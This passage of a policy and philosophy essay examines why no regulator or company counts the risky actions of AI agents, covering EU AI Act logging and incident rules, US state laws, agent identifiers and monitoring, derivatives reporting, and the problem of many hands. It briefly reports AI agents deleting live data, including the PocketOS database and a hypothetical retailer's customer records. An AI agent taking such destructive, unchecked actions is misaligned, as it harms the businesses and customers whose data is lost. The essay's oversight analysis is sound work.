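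*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that even a good technical log of inputs, outputs and tool calls doesn't fully serve Article 12's purpose. Many serious failures happen because it was unclear who was supposed to decide or check something. The paper proposes a minimum record of how people and the system worked together. This would help show, for example, whether anyone at the employer really looked at a rejection before it went out, which tool calls alone can't show. Each employer's log would be more useful, but the logs would still be separate.

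These rules would not require logs for most of the agents in the examples so far. Tidying a retailer's customer records is not on the list of high-risk uses, and neither is ordinary programming, which made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. PocketOS could have lost its database in the same way even if the Act had been fully in force.

The logging rules are not yet in force even for hiring agents, because an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed their start from August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The text of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. An employer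 that buys a hiring agent in 2027 might therefore never have to keep its logs, and it isn't obvious whether moving the agent to a newer model would be a significant change.

### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 of the Act comes closer to requiring a count. A provider must actively collect and analyse data on how its high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers (Springlex, *Article 72*). The company with 300 employers as customers could use this data to count the applicants its agent had rejected across all of them. It could instead track only complaints and error rates, because its duty is to check that the system still complies with the Act.

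The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. If the template included a count of certain kinds of actions, different providers' figures could become comparable for the first time. But providers could omit the count, because the Omnibus replaced the binding template called for in the original Act with guidance.

### Reports of serious incidents

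Article 73 is about harm that has already happened. *Article 72*, a page on the Act by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, begins its explanation of a serious incident with death and serious damage to health. The full definition also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of the law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

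The provider must report each incident to the authority in the country where it happened. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the normal deadline as 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The deadline falls to 10 days for a death and to two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. A deployer that notices an incident tells the provider first.

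National authorities must then immediately notify the Commission, so one body should eventually hear about serious incidents throughout the EU. But counting the notifications could give the wrong number. An incident that affects people in three countries should lead to three national reports, all of which reach the Commission. The count would also miss some incidents, because providers in sectors with equivalent reporting rules have to use Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights. Their other incidents will be in other regulators' files.

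Authorities could learn little about risky actions from even a perfect count of these reports. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns. But if reports of discrimination by hiring agents doubled, authorities would still need to know how many applicants the agents had assessed to interpret the rise.

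Sources also disagree about when Articles 72 and 73 start to apply. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* dates both from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus supports this date, because it postpones only three sections of Chapter III, and these articles are in Chapter IX. Pinsent Masons, a law firm writing about the provisional deal before its adoption, listed monitoring and incident reporting among the high-risk rules that lawmakers planned to delay. The practical difference may be small, because the duties fall on providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A provider could reasonably argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system to report on.

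### The most capable models and US state laws

Separate EU rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. Under Article 55, developers of these models must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 adds details, including reporting deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. These rules apply even if nobody uses the model for hiring or medicine, so they could cover coding agents. But they require reports only for serious harm, and a developer can't report actions by a customer's agent that it never learns about.

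California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The normal deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. From 2027, the Office must publish an annual report that combines incidents across developers without naming the developers.

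That report will total incidents across firms, but only very rare ones. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Most of its incident categories involve such a risk materialising or somebody being hurt. Neither the PocketOS deletion nor millions of deletions that went well would qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It doesn't require them to count ordinary actions either.

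| Rule | What it produces | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Logs, normally kept for at least six months | The provider and deployer; authorities can ask for them |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | The provider's analysis of its own system | The provider |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A report on each serious incident | A national authority or the AI Office, then the Commission |
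| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | A report on each serious incident with a very capable model | The AI Office, sometimes national authorities |
| SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments | California, which will publish combined incident figures |
| RAISE Act | Incident reports | New York |

None of these laws requires companies to report how many risky actions their AI systems take, or any public body to add up those numbers.

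### Could a regulator ask for the number anyway?

The Omnibus gave the AI Office powers that might help with this. The Office is now solely responsible for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. This presumably includes Claude Code and ChatGPT's agent, but not Cursor's agent running on Claude. Officials can request information, enter offices, copy records and order a company to keep data it would otherwise delete. A company that refuses can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, and one that gives incorrect answers can be fined.

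With these powers, the AI Office could establish how many deletions one developer's own agent had made, if that mattered to a case. The powers probably don't extend to collecting regular statistics on the whole industry. The order to keep data covers what the Office needs to assess whether a company complies with the Act, and no rule in the Act limits how many risky actions agents may take. An order also can't recover prompts that a company has already deleted.

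The Omnibus lists technology codes that describe which systems an assessment body is qualified to check. One code covers emerging AI technologies "including Agentic AI". At first, the codes will help to count assessors rather than the actions AI systems take.

### What developers publish voluntarily

Developers could publish the number voluntarily, but they mostly don't. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores large developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index also changed its questions, so the fall may not be entirely due to developers becoming less open. How models are used after release, and the effects of that use, were among the subjects companies disclosed least about, along with training data and computing power.

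Staufer and colleagues' index of 30 agents found no public information for over half of its safety items. Even Anthropic's study of a million tool calls gives percentages but no total.

### Labelling the agents

In 2024 Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, but recommended studying these measures rather than introducing them immediately. Identifiers would help most with a count, because banks and websites can't count what agents do until they can tell agents from people.

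Suppose the retailer's agent pays a supplier £900. With an identifier, the payment would go roughly like this:

1. The company that runs the agent attaches a short label to the payment request, in the same way that a browser adds its name when it loads a page.
2. The bank reads the label and records that an agent made the payment.
3. The label points to an "agent card", which describes the underlying model, the tools the agent may use, its purpose, and who built and runs it.
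4. At the end of the month, the bank counts the payments with labels and passes the number to a regulator.
5. If somebody reports a fraud, the regulator uses the label to find the card, then asks the company that runs the agent to investigate or shut it down.

How useful and how intrusive labelling is depends on decisions about which actions carry a label, who can read it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent acted. The bank's monthly number needs only labels showing that some agent acted. Step 5 needs labels that identify the particular agent, which also make it possible to follow one person's agent from shop to shop.

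Even a unique label doesn't solve the duplicate problem. If the agent makes 50 payments, all 50 can carry the same label. The bank and the retailer would each record 50 payments, and they would also need a separate number for each payment to match their records.

Activity logs would let investigators work backwards from harm, and they can be more or less detailed depending on the risk. With real-time monitoring, software checks each action as it happens and needn't store anything. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter that deletes a harmful message without keeping a copy of the chat. They suggest that it could also raise an alarm when many agents together pass some threshold, for example if thousands of them started moving money at once. This alarm would need a running count across agents, but only over a short period and for a kind of behaviour that somebody had already anticipated.

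Agents on private hardware have no hosting platform to attach the label. Chan and colleagues suggest two ways to reach some of them. A cloud company could ask customers who run large numbers of agents on its servers to show that they use identifiers and logs. Banks and other services could refuse requests from agents without a label from a trusted source. The second measure would reach even an agent on a home computer if it used the bank. But an agent could still open the bank's ordinary website and act like a human customer, and the count would then miss the agents that avoided labelling this way.

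### Governments asking for data

Stein and colleagues start with governments, which need information about AI that companies hold. They want governments to link three kinds of data: where companies have built models into their products, how people use those products, and what harm results. For example, if one dataset showed that most large employers use the same two systems to screen applicants, and another showed complaints of discrimination, a regulator would know which two systems to look at first.

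The process is deliberately gradual. Officials choose a figure that might be useful, request it, analyse what they get, and decide whether to keep asking for it. The proposal lists figures to start with, and several are close to what a count would need.

| Figure to request | What it could show | Problem they identify |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total amount of processing | How fast use is growing | Coarse, and a survey might be enough |
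| Use by sector and region | Whether an important sector depends on a few models | Could reveal gaps in the market to competitors |
| How much products use tools | How far systems can act by themselves | The tools used may be confidential |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | The amount of misuse | Rewards companies for not finding it |

The list has no line for the number of deletions, payments or messages. Adding one under tool use would be easy if the companies and the government could agree on what to count.

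Britain already collects other data in similar ways. The Office for National Statistics receives combined figures from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it require businesses to answer surveys. Stein and colleagues see voluntary supply as lighter-touch and more flexible than compulsory requests, but warn that it depends on goodwill and on which companies take part. If three developers with careful customers send in their figures and a fourth doesn't, an official who scales up from the three would probably underestimate the total and couldn't tell by how much.

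They also cite other industries in which monitoring has helped. The US drug regulator combines data on whole populations with individual doctors' reports, and can add a warning to a drug or withdraw it. Investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. A count alone wouldn't do this, because in both cases somebody also had the authority and money to act on the findings.

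### Who should hold the count

| Holder | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and hosting platforms | A few companies see requests from thousands of operators | They see requests, not results, and decide what to publish |
| Operators | They know what their agents did and whether it was a test | There are too many of them, and some keep no logs |
| A public body | It can compel companies to report in one format | It becomes a powerful and attractive store of information |
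| An independent third party | It has less reason to favour companies or the government | It has neither data nor money unless somebody provides them |

Leaving the count with developers would be cheapest, but readers would have to trust a company's figures about its own product.

A public body seems the most likely to get complete figures, because even a company that expects its numbers to look bad would have to send them. An independent body could do the technical work under the same legal powers, which would keep the raw figures away from the police and the tax office. Chan and colleagues mention data trusts, in which trustees accountable to users decide who may see the users' information. Companies might cooperate more with such an arrangement. It would still need permanent funding, and Stein and colleagues point out that industry-funded monitoring can be poor unless the incentives are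 right.

The most practical arrangement is probably for hosting platforms to report tool calls in a standard format to a public or independent body. That body would examine a random sample of operators to estimate what share of the calls ran and had real effects.

### The objections

The most serious concern is surveillance. If an agent does someone's shopping, banking and correspondence, a record of its actions is almost a record of the person's life. Chan and colleagues add that agents may be easier to watch than people, because nearly everything passes through a few companies. A total doesn't require this detail, since a bank can report 2 million agent payments without saying who made them. Chan and colleagues recommend giving each party only the least detailed data that will do its job, from combined figures to records that identify people. But someone has to check the combined figures,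 and may need to open some of the underlying records to do so. This is a reason to give a few inspectors limited access, on terms similar to those Anthropic set for its own reviewers, rather than create a national database of agent logs.

Labels could also concentrate power. If every bank accepted only agents from certified companies, people would have to use those companies' agents, even if the agents kept excessive logs or worked badly in their language. A small developer might never get certified. Chan and colleagues suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives any website a free security certificate, so that anyone could label their own agent without going through a large company. They also suggest requiring labels only where the stakes are high, such as for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

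Small firms can fairly complain about cost, and lawmakers often respond by exempting them. Some of the EU's rules for online platforms, for example, apply only to those with more than 45 million users. A similar exemption could badly undercount risky actions. In the earlier example, 50,000 operators each took 20,000 risky actions a year, a billion in all. If only operators with more than a million risky actions a year had to report, the official total would be zero. Exempting small operators makes sense only if the platforms that host them report the operators' requests instead.

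Companies will say that the figures are trade secrets, and they are partly right, since competitors could use figures on usage by sector to find customers. Stein and colleagues reply that some publicity may be good for competition and that complete secrecy has its own danger, because a regulator that promises it can end up putting companies' interests ahead of public safety. Secure aggregation and added noise, described above, could protect most firms if the group is large enough. They would do little to protect developers in a market with only four big ones, because each could subtract its own figure from the total and make a good guess at the others.

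Selective reporting is harder to prevent. A developer whose classifier catches 90% of risky calls will report almost twice as many as an equally risky competitor whose classifier catches half. If newspapers then call the first developer more dangerous, it will have a good reason to use a worse classifier. Auditing the classifiers would help, as would counting something that requires less judgement, such as every call that deletes live data. Regulators would help even more by punishing companies for wrong or missing numbers but not for high ones.

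### How regulators tried to count derivatives

Financial regulators have attempted something similar with derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Before 2008, firms made many of these contracts privately, without an exchange. They included credit default swaps, which work much like insurance in that the seller pays the buyer if a certain borrower fails to repay its debts.

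Each bank knew its own contracts, and its supervisor could ask to see them, but nobody knew in full who owed what to whom. The insurer AIG had sold protection on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt. Each customer could see only its own contract with AIG, so it couldn't tell that AIG had promised more than it could pay. The US government had to rescue the company in September 2008.

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in the same week, and its case shows that a missing total can also make things look worse than they are. Some estimates put the swaps on Lehman's debt at around $400 billion, and investors worried that the sellers would go bankrupt too. DTCC, an industry-owned company, kept a database that covered most of these contracts and put the total at $72 billion. Many firms had both bought and sold protection, so most of the debts cancelled out, and firms paid only about $5.2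 billion in the end. All three figures measured the exposure in some way, but the largest was nearly 80 times the smallest.

In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed that firms should report all such private contracts to trade repositories, which are central databases that regulators can search. The reports included the parties, the type of contract, the amount, and the start and end dates. Reporting began in the United States at the end of 2012 and in the EU in February 2014.

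Regulators soon had an enormous amount of data but still struggled to produce a total. In 2013 Scott O'Malia, a member of the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, complained that its staff couldn't find the JPMorgan trader nicknamed the "London Whale" in the new data. The trader's positions had lost the bank over $6 billion the year before. The reports existed, but firms had filled in the fields differently, and the repositories had stored the reports in different formats.

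Duplicate reports were the other difficulty. In the EU both parties had to report each contract, partly so that regulators could compare the two versions. If a German and a French bank agreed a €100 million swap, each reported it, possibly to a different repository, and anyone who added up the databases got €200 million. Both reports were supposed to carry the same transaction number, but banks often failed to agree on one, and then nobody could be sure whether two similar reports described one swap or two.

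Halving the total doesn't work either, because not every contract appears twice. If the French bank's partner is in New York, the EU databases contain one report and an American repository may contain another. Under US rules, normally only one party had to report, which avoided duplicates at home but not across borders. Regulators also couldn't easily see each other's data. Until 2015, under American law, a foreign regulator could get access to a repository's data only by promising to cover the repository's legal costs, which many could not do.

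International bodies published a common standard for transaction numbers in 2017, eight years after the G20's decision. The EU introduced a more uniform reporting format in April 2024. In effect, governments collected the data before agreeing on how to identify a trade, and they spent more than a decade fixing the resulting problems.

The same mistake would be easy to make with agents. If the EU, California and a few large developers each started counting actions next year, one deletion could be counted as one tool call in one dataset, 4,100 records in another and one completed job in a third. Giving each action a shared ID number would take little work if software did it from the start, but much more once thousands of operators had built their own systems without it.

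Another CFTC programme may be a better model for limiting what people must disclose. As Chan and colleagues describe it, traders whose positions exceed a certain size must identify themselves, so that the regulator can add up each trader's positions across accounts and brokers. Traders below that size can stay anonymous. For agents, a regulator could collect plain counts from every hosting platform and ask for names only when one operator's agents moved very large sums.

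Derivatives were in some ways easier to track than the actions of AI agents. Both parties to a swap know that it exists and roughly what it is worth, because it is a legal contract. But when an agent deletes a folder, the folder's owner may not find out for weeks. Swap dealers are also mostly banks and other licensed firms, whose regulators know where to find them, while no regulator has a list of the people who run agents on their own computers.

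## The problem of many hands and whether ignorance of the total is an excuse

Suppose agents cause 100 serious losses in a year, and most people agree that this is too many. Each of the 50,000 operators in the earlier example can point out that its agents can be expected to cause only one such loss every 500 years. The hosting platforms can say that they never learned which requests ran, and the developers can say that they never saw most of the requests. All of these statements may be true, and together they leave nobody to blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and they wrote about it long before AI agents existed.

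### From government offices to software

The name comes from political theory. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, observes that many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, which makes it hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. He rejects the two usual answers of blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or blaming the government as a whole. The person at the top may have had little to do with the decision, and blaming the whole government treats the official who pushed a policy through the same as the one who argued against it. Thompson would instead ask of each official whether that person helped to cause the outcome and did so willingly and knowingly. Officials can offer excuses about causes, such as "Somebody else would have done it anyway," or about their state of mind, such as "I didn't know."

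Looking to the top of the hierarchy works even less well for AI agents, because the companies involved have no common boss. The kitchen appliance retailer and the model's developer can't give each other orders.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Nissenbaum, list the four barriers to accountability that she described:

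- **Many hands.** So many people contribute to a system that it is hard to attribute the outcome to any of them.
- **Bugs.** Developers can shrug off errors as an unavoidable part of software.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the machine as if it were a moral agent. Live Science's headline about PocketOS, a confession in the first person, shows how easily this happens.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies own and sell software but avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

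Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff had all contributed. Another problem was that nobody connected the cases in time. After an overdose at a Texas hospital in 1986, the manufacturer told the hospital that it knew of no similar accidents, although there had already been several elsewhere, according to the standard investigation, published by Leveson and Turner in 1993. The hospital knew of only its own case and had no way to find the others. The manufacturer was in a much better position to add them up, as a hosting platform is now.

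In their 2015 book, Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem of many hands as a case where it is reasonable to blame a group as a whole for an outcome, but unreasonable to blame any one of its members for it (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*). An earlier article on climate change, *The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011), described it as a gap in the distribution of responsibility. A case with many contributors is therefore not automatically a problem of many hands. If an investigation finds that one engineer ignored a warning, it is reasonable to blame that engineer, so there is no gap.

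### The conditions for blame

Van de Poel and his co-authors treat a party as blameworthy only if it meets five conditions. The table shows how these conditions apply to the retailer's deletion and to the 100 losses.

| Condition | One deletion of 4,100 customers | 100 losses across 50,000 operators |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity: it can understand and act on moral reasons | The employee can, and so, arguably, can the companies | Each operator can, but the 50,000 have no way of deciding anything together |
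| Causality: something it did or failed to do contributed | The employee, the retailer, the hosting platform and the developer all contributed | Every operator contributed a little |
| Knowledge: it knew, or could have known, what might follow | The retailer could have known that customers with a ten-year guarantee still mattered | Nobody had the total |
| Freedom: nobody forced it | The employee could have asked for a list first | Each could reduce its own actions, but not anyone else's |
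| Wrongdoing: it did something it shouldn't have | Probably, if the retailer let an agent delete live records without a check | Unclear, if every operator took reasonable care |

Several parties contributed to the single deletion, but this left no gap in responsibility. A reasonable person could read down the middle column and blame the retailer. The model's developer is much less to blame because it had no way of knowing about the guarantees.

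A well-known example suggests that operators can meet the causality condition for responsibility even when no one's share is large enough to notice. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand (2023) discuss three people who each pour some of a substance into a lake without knowing about the others. Two portions are enough to poison it, so each person can claim that staying at home would have made no difference. Van de Poel and Sand find it wrong to excuse all three on this ground. They suggest asking whether there is at least one situation in which the person's choice would have decided the outcome. Each person's choice meets this test, because it would have been decisive if only one of the others had come. They accept that the test may be too weak for other cases.

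The operators have less of an excuse than the people at the lake, because expected harm has no threshold. If one operator stopped taking its 20,000 risky actions, the expected number of losses would fall from 100 to 99.998. That difference is very small, but the operator makes it whatever the others do.

The answer changes if the outcome in question is that losses exceeded some limit, such as 50 a year, because no single operator could have prevented that. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) examines a definition under which someone is responsible for an outcome only if they could have prevented it. In one of its examples, two factories each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant. Neither can stop the other from releasing a harmful amount, so neither counts as responsible even if both release everything they have. One proposed fix is to look for higher-order responsibility, roughly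 responsibility for allowing a situation in which nobody is responsible. When nobody keeps a count, that responsibility would fall on whoever could have arranged for someone to keep one.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call it "too quick" to claim that individual responsibility sometimes cannot be found even in principle. They think such claims result mainly from the method used to look for it. The two descriptions of the operators' case support them to some extent. No operator is at fault for "more than 50 losses", but thousands may each be at fault for "0.002 expected losses that a cheap precaution would have prevented".

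The definition also requires a group that can reasonably be held responsible, and 50,000 businesses that have never heard of each other are hardly a group. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the 2015 book allows for "occasional collections", whose members have no shared aim but could reasonably be expected to organise themselves to prevent harm. Its case study is a manure-processing plant in the Netherlands that involved farmers, agricultural organisations, a ministry and the European Community. A handful of large developers and hosting platforms would fit the description of an occasional collection much better than the operators do, because they know of each other, their staff meet, and they could agree on a format for counting tool calls.

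### Two problems that are easily confused with it

People are less likely to act when they think others could, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, participants heard someone apparently having a seizure in another room. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

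Each of those listeners could have helped, and most people would say each should have. The experiment tests what people do when responsibility is clear enough, whereas the problem of many hands is about whether anybody is responsible at all. If staff at a hosting platform didn't count deletions because they assumed the operators did, that would be diffusion of responsibility, and telling one named person to count them would probably solve it. But the platform's figure still wouldn't include anyone else's deletions, so nobody would have the total even if every employee at every company were conscientious.

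*Diffused responsibility*, a paper about AI systems that help doctors make decisions, uses "diffusion" differently, to mean the way responsibility spreads among everyone involved. It argues that a responsibility gap appears only when people manage this spread badly. On that view, a hospital that agreed in advance who is responsible for what would have no gap.

The responsibility gap is the other related idea. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) credits Andreas Matthias with introducing the term in 2004 for machines whose behaviour their manufacturers can't foresee. If nobody could have predicted or controlled what a learning machine did, it seems unfair to blame anybody for it.

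Not everyone accepts that responsibility gaps exist. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* describes Daniel Tigard's argument against them. He argues that if someone can trace the machine's behaviour to a human, that human is responsible, and that if nobody can, and machines can't appropriately be blamed, then it was a mistake to demand a culprit. Christian List has suggested that some AI systems could bear responsibility themselves, much as companies do.

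The total number of risky actions is unknown whichever side of this dispute is right. Suppose agents were fully understood, and everyone knew that exactly one deletion in 10 million destroys something valuable. No agent would surprise anybody, so there would be no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. But the expected number of losses would still depend on the number of deletions, which nobody would know. Unpredictable agents make the problem worse because the rate is then uncertain too.

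### When the hands belong to separate companies

Thompson's officials all worked for one government, which could at least order them to hand over their files. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, a 2023 paper by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, examines contributors that are separate companies exchanging data. No single company produces the result, because one company's model runs on another's servers inside a product made by a third. Each company has contracts with the companies it deals with directly and often knows little about anyone further along the chain. The paper calls the limit of what a company can see its "accountability horizon".

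If the retailer bought its assistant from a software vendor instead of building it, the retailer would know the vendor but might not know which company hosts the model, or that the vendor changed models in March. The host would have the vendor's account but might never have heard of the retailer. After a single bad deletion, an investigator could trace what happened by asking each company in turn for its records. The total number of risky actions would be harder to find this way, because they are spread over thousands of chains of companies, and nobody has a reason to start investigating the chains in which nothing went wrong.

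Holding a superior responsible for what subordinates do doesn't work well here either. Some proposals would hold someone responsible for an automated car as a commander is responsible for troops. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* argues that such cars come from spread-out networks with no clear hierarchy, so it is difficult to determine in advance who is in command.

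Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, adds that responsibility also involves the people affected, who may demand reasons for what happened to them. The repair firm can demand that the retailer explain the firm's missing customers. It is harder to say who could demand reasons for the total, because the victims of 100 separate losses don't know about one another, and each will probably blame its own loss on bad luck.

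### The argument from ignorance

A developer, platform or operator could defend itself with a simple argument:

1. A party is to blame for an excessive total risk only if it knew, or should have known, of that risk.
2. None of the parties knew.
3. None of them should have known, because none could obtain the records.
4. So none of them is to blame.

The conclusion follows if the three statements before it are true. The first has the most support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* reports that philosophers usually blame someone for an action only if the person had sufficient control over it and sufficient awareness of what they were doing. Someone who poisons a guest because a stranger secretly replaced the sugar with poison is not guilty by any sensible standard.

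The words "or should have known" are more controversial. Some philosophers, including Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman, hold that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if their ignorance results from something they did while knowing it was wrong. On this view, an operator who never thought about logging would be blameless, however careless that seems. Most courts, and probably most people, are stricter. They blame a driver for not noticing a red light, even if they can't find an earlier decision to be inattentive.

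### How much a party needs to know

Nobody knew the exact total, but it is less clear that nobody knew the fact that matters for responsibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* lists several things a person might need to be aware of, such as the fact that an action could have a certain consequence, or that it has a morally significant feature, like harming others. A person can be aware of these things without knowing the total. For example, a driver who knows that cars kill many people each year would not be excused by not knowing how many.

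Whether a party needs to know the total depends on the decision it has to make. Suppose an operator takes 20,000 risky actions a year, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a serious loss of £100,000. Its expected harm is £200 a year. If a setting that delays deletions would prevent half of that, it is worth £100 a year. The operator should switch it on if doing so costs £30, but need not if it costs £2,000. It can work this out without knowing how many risky actions the other 49,999 operators take, so ignorance of the total is no excuse for skipping the £30 precaution.

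The total does matter when one party pays for a precaution on behalf of everyone. Suppose the model's developer could halve the losses by spending £500,000 a year on better training. Each risky action carries an expected loss of one penny, so the improvement saves half a penny per action and pays for itself above 100 million actions a year. The developer could decide with a rough estimate of the total, such as 300 million to 3 billion, because every figure in that range justifies the spending. It couldn't decide if its estimate ran from 10 million to 10 billion, because that range includes totals too low to justify the spending.

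The excuse of ignorance is therefore strongest for agents on private hardware, where estimates are worst. Each large hosting platform has counts of its own requests and could make a reasonable guess at its market share. A developer that says it couldn't know whether the total was above 100 million probably hasn't tried to work it out.

Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, similarly argues that holding an executive responsible doesn't require showing that they should have foreseen a particular mistake by a particular team. Some kinds of failure are common enough in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take reasonable precautions. The same would apply to a developer whose agents can delete data. It could have foreseen that an agent would eventually delete some company's database, even though it couldn't have foreseen that the company would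 be PocketOS.

Ignorance is a better excuse when nobody has reason to suspect a problem. If experienced people believed that agents' deletions were almost always reversible, a developer that shared this belief would have had little reason to count them. Each widely reported incident weakens this excuse.

### Records that are missing by choice

Even if none of the parties could obtain the records when they needed them, some records were missing because of something a party had done earlier. Holly Smith's 1983 article *Culpable Ignorance* is about cases like this. In one example, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyesight. A recent issue of a medical journal had described the danger, but the doctor hadn't read it and didn't know.

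Smith separates the harmful act from an earlier "benighting act" that left the person ignorant. The doctor's benighting act was not reading the journal, and an operator's might be leaving logging switched off when it set up its agents. A person can also prevent later discovery, for example by destroying a file, and a platform may do the same by deleting a log. Or a person can have all the facts and fail to draw the obvious conclusion. A developer may know both its total traffic and the share of its calls that are irreversible without anyone multiplying the two.

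Ignorance is culpable only if the later harm was among the risks the person knew about when choosing not to find out. An operator that turned off logging in 2022, when its model only drafted product descriptions, took no known risk with anyone's data. If it gave the same system a deletion tool in 2026 and left logging off, the risk was plain enough. Philosophers still disagree about how far the blame extends. Some say the doctor is to blame both for not reading the journal and for the baby's injury. Others say the doctor is to blame only for not reading it, as much as a colleague who skipped the same issue but happened to have no premature babies to treat that month.

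On the second view, a firm would be to blame for failing to keep records it should have kept, whether or not its own agents ever hurt anyone. This view is attractive because nobody would have to prove that the missing records led to some part of the total harm, which is usually impossible.

The narrower legal idea of wilful blindness treats some people who avoid the truth as if they knew it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court required that a defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company might meet that test if it told its engineers not to calculate a monthly total because its lawyers were afraid of the answer, but an operator wouldn't meet it merely by never looking at its logging settings.

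### Two replies on behalf of the companies

The companies can reply that they sometimes owe it to their customers to delete records. A law firm's clients have a right to confidentiality, and a hosting platform that has signed a zero data retention contract would break the contract by keeping their documents. Smith's approach supports this reply. If the doctor had missed the journal because of a week spent treating the victims of a train crash, missing it would not have been wrong, and the resulting ignorance would be innocent.

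The customers' rights are a good excuse for not having the text, but the platform could have kept a running count of deletion calls without storing anyone's documents, so they are a poor excuse for not having a number. Those rights do explain why the platform can't check such a count afterwards. A platform that never counted anything needs another explanation, which it might have if its customers had refused even a count.

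The companies can also reply, correctly, that no firm can force its competitors to share, and nobody is to blame for failing to do the impossible. But each firm can produce its own part of the total. If a total needs figures from five developers and none has published one, all five can truthfully say they couldn't have known the total, though each helped keep the other four from finding out.

If only one developer published its figures, its reputation would still suffer. Newspapers would report that its agents had made 80 million irreversible tool calls, while competitors whose agents had made more published nothing. This risk makes it easier to understand, and perhaps excuse, a developer's refusal to publish its figures for public comparison. It is a much weaker reason to refuse to give them confidentially to a regulator, or to oppose a rule requiring every developer to report them.

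Even a firm with all its records might be unable to learn much from them. Kolt warns that monitoring, a standard way to control someone who acts on another's behalf, may not work for AI agents because of their speed and scale. A company with a billion logged actions has the information in some sense, but no group of people could read it all. That is a reasonable excuse for missing individual actions that nobody flagged, but a weak one for not knowing the total, because a count is one of the few things a computer can produce from a billion log entries without analyzing each one closely.

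### Responsibility without blame

Even if every premise were true, the argument would show only that nobody is to blame. The 2015 book distinguishes five meanings of responsibility, and blameworthiness is one of them. Under three others, a party may have to account for what happened, repair the damage, or make sure that something happens in future. The fifth meaning is a virtue, the habit of taking on responsibilities with good judgement.

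Van de Poel and Sand argue that it is fair to demand an explanation from someone as soon as there is a reasonable suspicion that the matter was under their control. In their example, a person suddenly slaps someone during a conversation. It is fair to ask why, even if the slap turns out to be the result of a seizure and blame would be unfair. In the same way, a regulator could reasonably ask every hosting platform how many deletions its customers' agents requested last year. A platform might acceptably answer that it doesn't know and explain why, but refusing to answer wouldn't be acceptable.

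People can also have a duty to repair damage they aren't to blame for. Some philosophers hold that causing harm is sometimes enough, and the person with the seizure should presumably call a doctor if the other person is hurt. The law often goes further and makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they weren't careless. Under a strict liability rule like this, ignorance wouldn't be an excuse, because the injured person wouldn't need to show what the company knew. But strict liability applies only when there is a particular injury and somebody who caused it. It would help the repair firm get its money back and make each company more careful, without requiring anyone to count the actions that did no harm.

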